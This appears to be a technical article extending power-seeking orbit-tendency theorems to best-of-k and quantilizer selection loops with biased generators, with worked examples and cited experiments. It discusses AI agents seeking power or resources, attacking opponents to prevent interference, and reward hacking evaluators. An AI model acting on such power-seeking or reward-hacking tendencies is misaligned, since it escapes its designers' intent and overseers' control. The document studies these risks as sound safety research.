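Theorem A.13 assumes that only expected utility affects an agent's choice. It doesn't assume that the agent chooses at random among acceptable plans, since it also covers maximisers, so a more careful way of choosing is not enough to escape it. Suppose an agent first discards every plan that would give it a lot of control over resources, and only then compares the expected utilities of the rest. Two plans with equal expected utility can now have different chances of being chosen, so the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to an agent that imitates human behaviour, because that agent's choices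 depend on what people do and not on a utility function.

Mixtures of these rules also have the tendency. For example, an agent might toss a coin to choose between satisficing and following the Boltzmann rule. Relabelling does not change the probabilities under either rule, and enlarging a set cannot lower its probability under either, so the same is true of their average. Lemma B.6 extends this to any combination of the probabilities that never decreases when one of them increases, such as the product of two plus a third.

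The two properties are essential because a mixture of rules that only have the tendency can lose it. For example, a second rule could differ from the one in the 66% example only in always taking the ghost when it ranks second instead of first. Each rule favours the fruits under four of the six arrangements and the ghost under two. If an agent tosses a coin to decide between the rules, it takes the ghost with probability (1 + 0.49)/2 = 0.745 under the four arrangements where the ghost ranks first or second, and with probability 0.49 under the other two. The mixture therefore favours the ghost under four arrangements and the fruits under two.

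Turner and Tadepalli also let the parameter be a probability distribution over utility functions. In a selection loop, this could describe an evaluator whose scores come from a randomly chosen human rater. Averaging over the raters preserves both properties, by lemma B.5. The orbit now consists of relabelled versions of the whole pool, with the same relabelling applied to every rater's scores. They prove this extension for every rule in the proposition except quantilizing, where their result covers only single utility functions.

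### Optimising less hard

Researchers have often proposed weaker optimisation as a safety measure. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes agents that optimise "less strongly" for their target. The idea is that reward hacking (scoring well in unintended ways) takes more optimisation pressure to discover than the intended behaviour. The paper presents this approach as unlikely to be worth the trade-off, because it would restrict all of the agent's planning and execution.

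Lemma B.9 raises a different problem, which would remain even if weaker optimisation had no drawbacks. The earlier loop has 3 candidate programs in A and 300 in B, and the evaluator gives every candidate a different score. If the loop keeps the top candidate, A wins in 1 of every 101 members of each orbit. If it instead picks at random among all candidates above a threshold, and more than six pass, at most three of those come from A and at least four from B, so B is more likely under every relabelling. In terms of the vote, relaxing the rule strengthens the tendency towards the larger set, although A's average probability over the orbit is 1/101 in both cases.

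*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a heap of apples to explain the appeal of "optimizing less hard". If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random choice is very likely safe, whereas a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one. That reasoning works when bad options are rare. If the larger set B holds the outcomes that designers want to avoid, choosing at random makes a bad outcome likely.

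The two arguments are about different risks. Weaker optimisation reduces the chance of picking a rare option that scores well only because the evaluator is wrong about it, while the orbit tendency concerns common options. Many discussions of satisficers missed the second risk and focused on the possibility, which MIRI also mentions, that a satisficer might build a maximiser as a convenient way to reach its threshold. By proposition A.11, a satisficer has the orbit tendency even if it builds nothing.

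Turner concluded that alignment is hard for agents that choose by expected utility because all such procedures are easy to retarget, and hence easy to aim at the wrong thing, not because they maximise too hard. If most outcomes in B are bad, then for every utility function that leads to a good outcome in A, at least n relabelled versions lead to B. The theorem supports the claim about maximisation, since the tendency towards B persists without maximisation. The claim about difficulty also depends on whether designers' mistakes resemble relabellings of a good utility function, and the theorem does not address how people arrive at the functions they write.

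### Two selection loops with uniform draws

Quantilizing and best-of-k are already selection loops. In quantilizing, the base distribution is the generator, u is the evaluator, and the picking rule chooses at random from the top fraction. For both loops, proofs show that most evaluators steer towards the larger set.

Turner and Tadepalli's proof that best-of-n selection meets the condition covers only uniform draws. In best-of-2 at the fork, the draw "ghost, apple" is as likely as "cherry, apple", so swapping the labels of ghost and cherry leaves the loop's probabilities unchanged. A generator that proposed the ghost more often than the cherry would break this symmetry.

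Uniform draws also remove the intended safety feature of quantilizers, because a uniform base distribution makes a bizarre plan exactly as likely as an ordinary one. MIRI suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. A quantilizer picks any action at most 1/q times as often as its base distribution does, so with q = 0.1 its expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. This bound is reassuring if the base distribution rarely produces harmful actions.

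Carey's experiments also suggest that much of the quantilizers' protection came from the base distribution, in this case human demonstrations, rather than from the picking rule. In three simulated games, Carey rewarded agents for a proxy that differed from the intended score, such as leaning forward when the goal was to hop forward. Reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than those agents on the intended score, but in two of the games they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players. In the hopping game, only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation.

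Drawing uniformly over outcomes also takes more skill than acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. In the full game, a Pac-Man who moves at random soon runs into a ghost. A Pac-Man who picks a final situation at random, and can reach it, usually has to survive the first level, because most final situations lie beyond it. Best-of-k with uniform draws over final situations therefore needs a generator that produces hard-to-reach final situations as often as easy ones.

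If a loop can produce only some of the candidates, we can let the menu C be that smaller set and count the copies inside it. Suppose a generator can write all 3 programs in A but only 30 of the 300 in B, and draws uniformly from those 33. The guaranteed ratio then falls from 100 to 10. If the generator can write only two of the 300, the part of B it can reach is too small to contain a copy of A.

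## Selection loops whose generator has its own preferences

A language model may be able to write all 303 programs from the earlier example and still write the same one in nearly every sample. With such a generator, whether most evaluators steer the loop towards the larger set depends on how many candidates the loop draws.

### Five conditions for a single round

Suppose a loop with evaluator u runs once, and its generator draws k candidates independently from a set C, with probability π(c) for candidate c. The lemmas of Turner and Tadepalli give an orbit tendency of strength n towards B if five conditions hold:

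1. The set of candidates survives relabelling, so each of the n swaps φᵢ turns C into C.
2. The generator gives a candidate and its relabelled version the same probability: π(φᵢ·c) = π(c).
3. The picking rule uses only the scores.
4. The loop can receive the relabelled evaluators φᵢ·u.
5. B contains n copies of A through the same n swaps.

If we relabel every candidate in a sequence of k draws with φᵢ and change the evaluator from u to φᵢ·u, the scores and their order stay the same. The relabelled candidates are still in C, and the generator draws them with the same probability as the originals. The rule therefore returns the candidate in the same position. Summing over all possible sequences gives f(X | u) = f(φᵢ·X | φᵢ·u), which is relabelling invariance, and the rest of the proof is the same as for the other decision rules.

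Some of the conditions are easy to meet. If the candidates are finished programs and the evaluator scores the programs themselves, swapping three programs with three others leaves the set of programs unchanged. A rule that returns the top-scoring candidate uses only the scores, unless it breaks ties in favour of shorter programs. It is harder to say which relabelled evaluators a loop could receive in practice, since nobody would write most of them. A trained language model clearly breaks the condition on the generator's probabilities.

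### Where the proofs need equal probabilities

The proof for best-of-k uses the uniform draw in equation 65. Before that step, Turner and Tadepalli relabel the candidates inside an average over all possible draws, which changes nothing because the picking rule depends only on scores. In equation 65, they replace uniform draws from C with relabelled uniform draws from φ·C, on the grounds that the swap maps C to itself and the distribution is uniform.

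With an uneven generator π, the relabelled draws come from a relabelled generator φ·π, which gives φ·c the probability that π gave c. Draws from π can replace these only if φ·π and π are the same distribution. Equation 76 in the proof for quantilizers uses the same step, since the cut-off score must stay the same when the swap is applied to the utilities but not to the base distribution.

One way to repair the proof is to relabel the generator together with the evaluator. The parameter is then the pair (u, π), the invariance holds for any π, and in every orbit the pairs that favor B outnumber those that favor the alternative by at least n to 1. But this counts over generators as well as evaluators, and a developer usually keeps one model and changes only the evaluator, so the relevant count holds π fixed.

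### How uneven language models are

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured what language models answer when many answers are equally good. The study sent 105 models 96 short requests for a single word, such as the name of a tree, and repeated each request eight times in separate conversations. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and the Sahara made up 99% of those for deserts. When the request was to pick any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the answers.

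The models gave their favourite answer an average share of 63%, whereas sampling the same answers in proportion to their frequency in text would give it 12%, so word frequency does not explain these favourites. The models' answers were also more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data. Much of the effect comes from training. In three open training pipelines with published intermediate versions, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, shifted the models furthest towards the common answers.

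These shares pool all 105 models, and eight samples from one model reveal little about its rare answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, but a model that named gouda 90% of the time would give the same result in 43% of such tests. The census therefore shows that the probabilities are far from equal, but not whether a particular rare answer has a probability of 1% or 0.01%.

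For longer answers, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions and found that the same model tends to repeat itself from sample to sample. Part of the evidence compares answers by their embeddings, numerical representations of meaning. Researchers dispute how strong this part of the evidence is. Parikh, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers already passed the similarity threshold, though some of the effect remained under their stricter test.

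### One outcome with probability 0.98

A small example shows how an uneven generator affects the count. There are three outcomes, a, b₁ and b₂, with A = {a} and B = {b₁, b₂}, so B contains two copies of A. The generator proposes a with probability 0.98 and b₁ and b₂ with probability 0.01 each. The loop is best-of-k, and the evaluator gives each outcome a different score, so there are six possible rankings. If the draws were uniform and k were at least 2, the loop would be more likely to select from B than from A under four of the six rankings.

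With the uneven generator, the result depends on where a ranks:

- If a has the highest score, the loop returns a unless none of the k draws is a, which has probability 0.02^k. The two evaluators of this kind favour A for every k.
- If a has the lowest score, the loop returns a only when every draw is a, which has probability 0.98^k.
- If a ranks second, the loop returns a unless it draws the better b. The probability of a is 0.99^k, minus 0.01^k for the case in which every draw is the worse b.

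An evaluator favours B once the probability of a falls below one half. Evaluators that rank a last reach this point at the 35th draw, when 0.98^k falls from 0.503 to 0.493. Those that rank a second reach it at the 69th, when 0.99^k falls from 0.505 to 0.4998.

| Draws k | Probability of a if a ranks first | if a ranks second | if a ranks last | Evaluators favouring A / B | Average probability of a |
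|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6 / 0 | 0.98 |
| 34 | 1.000 | 0.711 | 0.503 | 6 / 0 | 0.74 |
| 35 | 1.000 | 0.703 | 0.493 | 4 / 2 | 0.73 |
| 68 | 1.000 | 0.505 | 0.253 | 4 / 2 | 0.59 |
| 69 | 1.000 | 0.4998 | 0.248 | 2 / 4 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.006 | 2 / 4 | 0.36 |

Up to 34 draws, all six evaluators favour A, the smaller set, including the two that score it lowest. From 35 to 68 draws, those two favour B, but the other four still favour A. From 69 draws on, four of the six favour B, which matches the theorem's two-to-one ratio. The tendency appears even though the generator is as uneven as before, so the five conditions are sufficient for it but not necessary. Swapping a with either b now redirects the loop under both evaluators that favour A, as definition 3.5 requires.

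The average probability in the last column changes more slowly than the vote. At 69 draws, B wins the vote by 4 to 2, but the probability that the loop returns a, averaged over the six evaluators, is still 58%. This average does not fall below one half until 100 draws, and it approaches one third as k grows.

### How many draws it takes

Let m be the generator's total probability for all candidates that score higher than a. With k draws, the loop returns one of them with probability 1 − (1 − m)^k, which passes one half when k is about 0.69/m. This threshold is 69 draws if m is 1%, and about 693,000 if m is one in a million. If a model names the Sahara 99% of the time, the loop therefore needs 69 draws before it usually returns another desert, even if the evaluator ranks the Sahara last.

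There is also a ceiling that applies to every evaluator. A loop has to draw a candidate before it can return it, so best-of-k cannot return a set of candidates more than k times as often as the generator proposes it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes best-of-N as a reweighting of the generator's distribution. When no two answers have the same score, the probability of returning answer y is

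$$\pi_N(y) = \pi(y)\cdot N\,U(y)^{N-1},$$

where U(y) is the share of the generator's answers that score lower than y. With 16 draws, the highest-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely as before, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes 2,048 times less likely. The generator's own probability π(y) remains a factor for every N.

When the evaluator scores outcomes equally, drawing more candidates does not remove the generator's bias between them. Suppose the evaluator is a pass/fail test that a and b₁ pass and b₂ fails, and the loop picks at random among the draws that pass. On average, 98 of every 99 passing draws are a, so the loop returns a about 99% of the time no matter how many candidates it draws. Three such evaluators pass exactly two of the three outcomes. The two that pass a favour A for every k, and the one that passes only b₁ and b₂ favours B from 35 draws on. Two of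 the three evaluators therefore still favour A, the smaller set, however large k gets, whereas none would with uniform draws. Loops that write code often use pass/fail tests.

Spreading the same 2% over more alternatives makes the full ratio harder to reach. Suppose B has 100 outcomes with probability 0.0002 each, and therefore contains 100 copies of A. Most evaluators still favour B with 69 or more draws. But a ratio of 100 to 1 takes 3,466 draws, because B must win even when only one of its outcomes scores higher than a.

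A language model can also phrase its default answer in many ways, and the evaluator may score each wording separately. Suppose A consists of 100 wordings that share the 98%, and B of 200 wordings that share the 2%, so that B again contains two copies of A. Over a whole orbit, each distinct wording in a sample is equally likely to have the highest score, so B's average probability is its expected share of the distinct wordings drawn. With 100 draws, the loop draws on average about 63 different wordings from A and 2 from B, which gives B an average probability of about 3%. At most about 6% of the evaluators can then favour B, compared with the two thirds that the theorem guarantees for uniform draws. B's average reaches one half only at about 7,000 draws.

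Real texts can be worded in far more than 300 ways. If an evaluator's scores followed no pattern across wordings, a loop would return each kind of answer about as often as the generator proposes it, for any practical number of draws. Similarly, *Majority of the Bests* (2025) points out that picking the highest score is no better than picking at random if a reward model's scores are independent of correctness. In its example, the base model answers one question correctly 30% of the time, estimated from 1,400 samples, and best-of-N does better because the scores carry some information about correctness. An evaluator that scores answers by kind, for example by topic or length, behaves more like the example with three outcomes.

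### The same generator with a quantilizer

If the same generator is the base distribution of a quantilizer with top fraction q, the thresholds again depend on where a ranks. If a ranks last, the two b's, with total probability 0.02, fill the top fraction first, so the evaluator favours B when 0.02 is more than half of q, that is, when q is below 0.04. If a ranks second, only the better b, with probability 0.01, ranks above it, so the evaluator favours B when q is below 0.02. If a ranks first, the evaluator favours A for every q.

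Four of the six evaluators therefore favour B when q is below 0.02, two do when q is between 0.02 and 0.04, and none do when q is above 0.04. At q = 0.1, which is a fairly mild setting, all six favour the generator's default.

In both loops, the larger set wins under most evaluators only once selection is strong enough to outweigh the generator's bias. Weak selection also follows the generator's bias when it favours the larger set. If the generator proposed b₁ with probability 0.98 and the other two outcomes with probability 0.01 each, all six evaluators would favour B up to 68 draws, which is a stronger tendency than the theorem guarantees. From 69 draws on, the two evaluators that rank a first would favour A, and the ratio of evaluators favouring B to those favouring A would fall to two to one.

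Some rules deliberately limit the strength of selection. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called InferenceTimePessimism, which aims to prevent a loop from exploiting errors in its reward model. It samples answers in proportion to the generator's probability times a weight that grows with the score. A regularisation setting caps the weight, and additional draws do not raise the cap. In the example, B starts with a probability of 2%, so with any cap below 25 no evaluator could make the rule favour B over a. A safeguard against a bad evaluator would then also keep the loop close to the generator's defaults.

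### A conjecture about uneven generators

Turner and Tadepalli suspected that quantilizers do not need a uniform base distribution. Their conjecture B.13 is that the orbit tendency holds whenever every option in B is at least as probable as every option in A. A second part extends this from single utility functions to probability distributions over them. The conjecture would not cover the example above, where a is 98 times as probable as either b.

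No proof or refutation of the conjecture seems to have appeared since 2022, but the first part can be settled directly. The conjecture is true if the menu consists only of A and B and the two do not overlap. Suppose A takes up more than half of the top fraction q under some evaluator. Each swap replaces every A option in the top fraction with a B option that is at least as probable and therefore takes up at least as much room, so B takes up more than half after the swap. A similar comparison shows that two different swaps never lead to the same evaluator.

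As worded, however, the conjecture allows other options on the menu, and then it is false. Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and four options:

- a for certain, with base probability 0.2
- b for certain, with base probability 0.2
- a coin flip between a and c, with base probability 0.1
- a coin flip between b and c, with base probability 0.5

Let A contain only the certain a and B only the certain b. Swapping a and b turns A into B and leaves the menu unchanged, and the two options are equally probable, so the conjecture predicts that at least as many evaluators favour B as favour A. With q = 0.3 and the utilities 10, 6 and 0, the six arrangements give:

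| Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Options in the top 0.3 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | a (0.2), b (0.1) | A |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | a (0.2), flip between a and c (0.1) | A |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | flip between a and c (0.1), a (0.2) | A |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | b (0.2), a (0.1) | B |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | b (0.2), flip between b and c (0.1) | B |
| 0 | 6 | 10 | flip between b and c (0.3) | neither |

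Three evaluators favour A and only two favour B because of the last row, where the flip between b and c is so probable that it fills the whole top fraction and leaves no room for the certain b. In the third row, the matching case for a, the flip between a and c takes up only 0.1 and the certain a fills the rest. A corrected conjecture would also need a condition on the other options, for example that each swap leaves their probabilities unchanged.

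### Resampling until something interesting appears

Turner has pointed out another way a generator's bias can disappear. A quantilizer's base distribution may be safe mainly because most of its plans do nothing interesting, and people who get a dull plan will probably run the system again. Turner therefore divides the menu into safe interesting plans (A), power-seeking interesting plans (B) and uninteresting plans. For a quantilizer to be safe, its base distribution must have a high probability of producing a safe plan even when only the interesting plans are counted.

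Suppose that 98% of a generator's plans are uninteresting, 0.5% are interesting and safe, and 1.5% are interesting and power-seeking. A single draw is power-seeking 1.5% of the time. If people resample until they get an interesting plan, which takes 50 draws on average, the result is power-seeking 75% of the time. Resampling removes the uninteresting plans, so the result depends only on how often the generator produces interesting power-seeking plans relative to interesting safe ones.

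### Best-of-n in experiments

Researchers use numbers of draws on both sides of the example's thresholds. *BiasReducer* (2026) draws 16, 64 or 256 answers per prompt from two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. An original reward model and two edited versions of it then choose from the same fixed pools, so any difference between the chosen answers comes from the evaluator alone. The study records the answers' quality, wordiness and length. For a generator that gives one outcome 98% of the time, 16 draws would leave all six evaluators in the example at that outcome, 64 would move two away from it, and 256 would move four.

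There is a general bound on how far best-of-n can move a model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) takes it from Beirami and colleagues, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the same bound to relate best-of-n to reinforcement learning that penalises moving away from the original model. The bound concerns the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. For best-of-n, the divergence from the base model is at most

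$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

whatever the evaluator. This is 1.84 for 16 draws and 4.55 for 256, so 16 times as many draws raise the limit by only about 2.7.

The bound is loose for rare outcomes. Raising the probability of B from 2% to 50% requires a divergence of at least 1.27. The bound allows that much at 9 draws, but the example needed 35. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that best-of-n never returns an output the base model could not produce, and that its chance of finding a rare output depends on that output's base probability and the number of draws.

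Huang and colleagues prove a related result about answer quality. Their error bound compares best-of-N with a target distribution over answers and depends on the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the target and under the base model. In the example, a target that always returns b₁ has a ratio of 1/0.01 = 100. The part of the bound that comes from failing to draw good answers then shrinks roughly as e^(−N/100), which reaches one half at 69 draws, as in the table. Sriraman and Block (2026) likewise observe in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that N must be very large if the base model gives good answers much less probability than the target does.

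More draws also give the evaluator's mistakes more influence. The other part of the bound by Huang and colleagues grows with the square root of N. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, increasing N first raised the accuracy of best-of-N above that of the base model and then lowered it. Sriraman and Block assume that a reward model is accurate on typical answers from the base model because it learns from them. The evaluator is therefore least reliable on the rare answers that a loop reaches only with many draws.

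Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied this with far larger pools. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They treated scores from AlpacaRM, a well-established reward model, as the true scores. They then trained much smaller reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's pairwise preferences, in some runs with 25% label noise, and used these models to select answers. In the runs where the small model's errors mattered, the true score of the chosen answer first rose with n and then fell. They also prove that, as n increases, the expected true score either moves in only one direction or changes direction exactly once.

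In a more controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and altered the evaluator so that, only among its top-scoring answers, a higher score meant a worse answer. Even when this affected only the top 5%, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen setting gave a true score about 10% higher than plain best-of-n with around 50 or more draws. So small an error matters because, by the rule for the number of draws, best-of-n with 50 draws returns an answer from the evaluator's top 5% in 92% of cases.

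## Which evaluators the count ranges over

The more candidates a loop draws, the more its output depends on the evaluator, so it matters more which evaluators the theorem counts. It counts every evaluator that can be made by reassigning one evaluator's scores among the outcomes. Even ten candidates can give millions of these evaluators, and a developer would seriously consider only a handful of them.

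A set of evaluators is closed under permutation if it contains every relabelled version of each of its members. The proofs for particular decision rules assume a closed set, which automatically satisfies the second clause of definition 3.5. The evaluators that people build rarely form a closed set.

### Rewards for screens and rewards for items

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the difference with Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple room by room. They compare how many reward functions make a player leave the first room within 1,000 steps.

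Suppose the player always reaches the final screen with the highest reward, and a reward function may give any number to any screen. Some final screens are possible only if the player has left the first room. There are far more of these than of the others, because leaving opens up more rooms, more point totals and more combinations of items. By proposition C.4, the orbit tendency towards the screens that require leaving has a strength of at least

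$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{number of final screens that require leaving}}{\text{number of final screens that do not}} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 10,020 screens of one kind and 50 of the other, n would be 200. The proof uses the same kind of group swaps as the earlier example with 3 and 300 programs, and leaves 20 screens unused.

A player can also leave the room, come back and wait, and may then end on one of the 50 screens that can be produced without leaving. A player who ends on any other screen must have left, so the chance of leaving is at least the chance of ending on one of those other screens. The same ratio therefore holds for leaving itself (corollary C.6).

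Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that most of these reward functions would look like random noise to a person, so they repeat the analysis with a more realistic reward. Each of the game's four kinds of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets) has a weight, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the items the player holds at the end.

In the first room the player can end with a key or with nothing. A player who leaves can end with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with that of each of the other three items gives three relabellings, so the proved ratio is 3 to 1 (proposition C.9). For example, the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be arranged in 24 ways. The key has the highest weight in 6 of these, and an item outside the room does in the other 18. Turner and Tadepalli state the result for all real weights, but the last step of their proof covers only positive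 ones.

The ratio of 3 to 1 is a lower bound, and the ratio in the real game is probably much higher. A player who explores a few more rooms can hold both a sword and a key, which is worth more than a key alone whenever both weights are positive. If the player can reach that combination, all 24 arrangements favour leaving.

### The ratio depends on the evaluator's free parameters

The game and the player's skill are the same in both propositions. The guaranteed ratio falls from a possibly very large number to 3 because the relabellings now act on four weights instead of thousands of screens. Two screens that show the same items must get the same reward, so no choice of weights can favor one over the other. If the game had a fifth kind of item outside the first room, with its own weight, the same argument would guarantee a ratio of 4.

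A coarser evaluator can raise or lower the guaranteed ratio. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can settle in two states on the left, one marked with a triangle and one blank, or in three on the right, one marked with a circle, one with a star and one blank. If every state has its own reward, the right contains only one full copy of the left, and the theorem guarantees a one-to-one ratio. If the reward depends only on the shape, the triangle's weight can be swapped with the circle's or the star's, and the guarantee rises to two to one. In another of Turner's examples, an evaluator has one weight for being alive and one for being dead, which guarantees only one to one, even if rewards over states would give 1,000 to 1.

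Some evaluators with few parameters have no orbit tendency. Suppose the reward is one weight times an agent's horizontal position plus another weight times its vertical position. Going left leads to the positions (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). The agent goes left when both weights are negative and right when both are positive, and swapping the weights doesn't change either choice. The agent therefore always goes left in some orbits and always goes right in others.

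The signs of the weights therefore matter as much as their number. Turner argued that an agent trained in the strategy game StarCraft II with only negative weights on its resources would learn to throw them away, and would have no real tendency to seek power. A commenter replied that an agent with a large starting stock might build up its infrastructure to spend faster, and attack its opponent to prevent interference. Turner agreed that the answer depends on the game, but maintained that in the standard version, where players start with few resources, negative weights give the agent no incentive to build up or attack.

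### Evaluators that give everything the same score

If all four item weights are zero, every rearrangement of them gives the same evaluator, so the orbit has one member and relabelling cannot redirect the procedure. If that evaluator favours A, the theorem's inequality becomes 0 ≥ n × 1, which is false for every positive n.

The outcome then depends on the procedure's bias. A player who picks at random among the best final screens would usually leave the first room, because with zero weights all screens are equally good and most of them lie outside. A policy trained by reinforcement learning would tend to stay, because without reward it has nothing to learn from and it rarely gets out by chance. Turner and Tadepalli exclude the all-zero reward from their analysis of learning algorithms for this reason.

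Selection loops have the same problem whenever the evaluator gives every candidate the same score, because breaking ties at random preserves the generator's bias. This happens, for example, when a programming task is so hard that every candidate fails every test.

Swapping members of A with members of B can leave an evaluator unchanged even if the evaluator isn't constant everywhere. Suppose it checks only whether a program compiles, and every program in A and B compiles. Programs outside both sets may fail, but the swaps don't affect the evaluator, so they can't redirect the loop. If the generator is more likely to produce a program from A than one from B, the loop is also more likely to select one from A.

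### Scoring moves and scoring where they lead

In the earlier example from Montezuma's Revenge, most rewards for the first move lead to the player's death, while most rewards for final situations favour "down", the only safe move. Looking further ahead doesn't remove this difference if the evaluator still scores the moves. Suppose it scores the full list of buttons pressed over 1,000 steps. There are 5⁹⁹⁹ lists beginning with each of the five moves, because a player can keep pressing buttons after the game is over. Each first move is therefore best under one fifth of the evaluators in an orbit with distinct scores, whether or not it is fatal.

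If the evaluator scores only the sequence of screens, all lists of moves that begin with a fatal one lead to the same game-over screen and count as one outcome. A surviving player can still produce many different sequences. Turner concludes that the tendency to stay alive is strong for utility functions over observations alone, moderate for rewards that depend on states, and absent for utility functions over actions and observations together.

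A language model's answer resembles a list of button presses. An evaluator may score the answer's wording, the result of a test on it, or what happens when somebody acts on it, and the count depends on which of these it scores. Suppose a loop compares 15 written plans for a task and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Nine are different wordings of a plan to stop and hand the task back to a person. The other six describe three ways of carrying on, with two wordings each, and each way has a different result. Two of these ways pass an automated test, while the third way and stopping both fail it.

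| What the evaluator scores | Separate scores | Evaluators favouring stopping / carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Each wording | 15 | 3 / 2 |
| The test result | 2 | 1 / 1 |
| The consequence | 4 | 1 / 3 |

The table gives ratios for distinct scores. If the evaluator scores wordings, each of the 15 is equally likely to come first over the orbit, so stopping comes first nine times out of 15. This is only because there are more ways to write it, regardless of how many options it leaves open.

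When evaluators score test results, there are only two of them. One ranks a pass above a fail and makes the loop carry on. The other ranks a fail above a pass, and it favours stopping because nine of the 11 failing answers are wordings of the stopping plan. The ratio is one to one, but it includes this second evaluator, which nobody would build on purpose. Without it, the loop always carries on, but this follows from what the test measures, not from a majority among evaluators.

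The argument from the power-seeking theorems, that most evaluators favour carrying on because it leads to more results, applies only when evaluators score consequences. It also assumes that each plan has one certain result, since the copies it relies on can disappear when plans are lotteries.

Many evaluators fall between these cases. A reward model receives only the text of an answer, but it was trained on people's judgements and will often give similar scores to two wordings of the same advice. It then behaves more like an evaluator that scores a few kinds of answer than one that scores every text separately. Whether those kinds differ in their consequences depends on what the people who judged the answers paid attention to.

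### Natural evaluators

In 2021 a commenter on one of Turner's posts objected that closure under permutation was a central assumption and that people tend to specify "natural" utility functions, which are, for example, mostly continuous and dependent on only a few parameters. The commenter expected the basic argument to hold for most natural functions but was unsure how far it would generalise.

Turner agreed that this was a limitation and had already noted that the theorems did not account for how people express reward functions in practice. In a later post, Turner called the assumption unrealistic. Designers reward a football program for touchdowns or a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube, but most relabelled versions of these goals would reward some states highly and others poorly without following any simple rule. The follow-up work on feature weights was meant to address this problem.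 Turner still believed that methods for specifying goals are expressive enough for the theorems to apply in the appropriate situations, but gave no general proof.

The follow-up replaces full closure with a weaker requirement on the set D of plausible evaluators, given in the second clause of definition 3.5. Adding plausible evaluators that favour A makes this requirement harder to meet, because D must then contain n more evaluators for each one added.

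A small calculation shows how much the choice of D can matter. Suppose a loop compares five answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and returns the one the evaluator ranks highest. Let A contain the shortest and longest answers, and B the three in between.

| Evaluators allowed | Number of rankings | Favouring B / A |
|---|---|---|
| Any ranking | 120 | 72 / 48 |
| Longer is better, or shorter is better | 2 | 0 / 2 |
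| Closest to a target length is best | 8 | 6 / 2 |

An evaluator with one weight on length can rank only the longest or the shortest answer first. If all plausible evaluators are of this kind, they all favour the smaller set, although most rankings favour the larger set, B. An evaluator with a target length can rank any of the five answers first. Excluding targets that produce ties, such evaluators give eight different rankings. Six of these favour B, a larger majority than among all 120 rankings.

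Both are continuous functions with one parameter, so the commenter's description doesn't determine which side gets the majority. Varying the target length gives B a majority because it can make any answer rank first. No weight on length can make any of the three middle answers rank first.

Goals that an agent learns in training raise the same issue. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) points out that training shapes these goals to reflect people's preferences, so they are not random draws from all possible rewards. The paper still argues that incentives to seek power are likely to remain under some assumptions, one of which is that the agent learns a goal at all.

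### The no-free-lunch theorems

Researchers in search and optimisation faced a similar question about closure two decades earlier. David Wolpert and William Macready introduced the no-free-lunch theorem in 1995. It concerns search algorithms that evaluate candidates one at a time, use the scores so far to choose the next one, and never evaluate the same candidate twice. Any two such algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all functions from a finite set of candidates to a finite set of scores. This holds for any performance measure that depends only on the sequence of scores the algorithm obtains.

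Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015) credit Schumacher, Vose and Whitley with extending the theorem to smaller classes of functions closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, if all functions in a class are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the class is closed under permutation.

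If one of four candidates scores 1 and the others score 0, the orbit has four evaluators, one for each position of the 1. An algorithm that checks the candidates in order finds the 1 after one, two, three or four steps, which averages 2.5. Any other order, including the reverse, also averages 2.5. If we remove the evaluator that gives the 1 to the fourth candidate, the class is no longer closed, and checking in order takes two steps on average while checking in reverse takes three.

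Both this theorem and Turner and Tadepalli's rest on orbits. Igel and Toussaint show that every closed class consists of one or more complete orbits, and that an orbit contains exactly the functions that use the same scores the same number of times. But this theorem is about average performance, while Turner and Tadepalli's is about which set of candidates is favoured. Consider two loops that each evaluate a single candidate, one always a and the other always b₁. Across the six evaluators that assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to a, b₁ and b₂ in some order, both loops average 5, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. Yet with A = {a} and B = {b₁, b₂}, the first loop always returns a member of A and the second always returns a member of B. Loops with equal average performance can therefore favour different sets of candidates.

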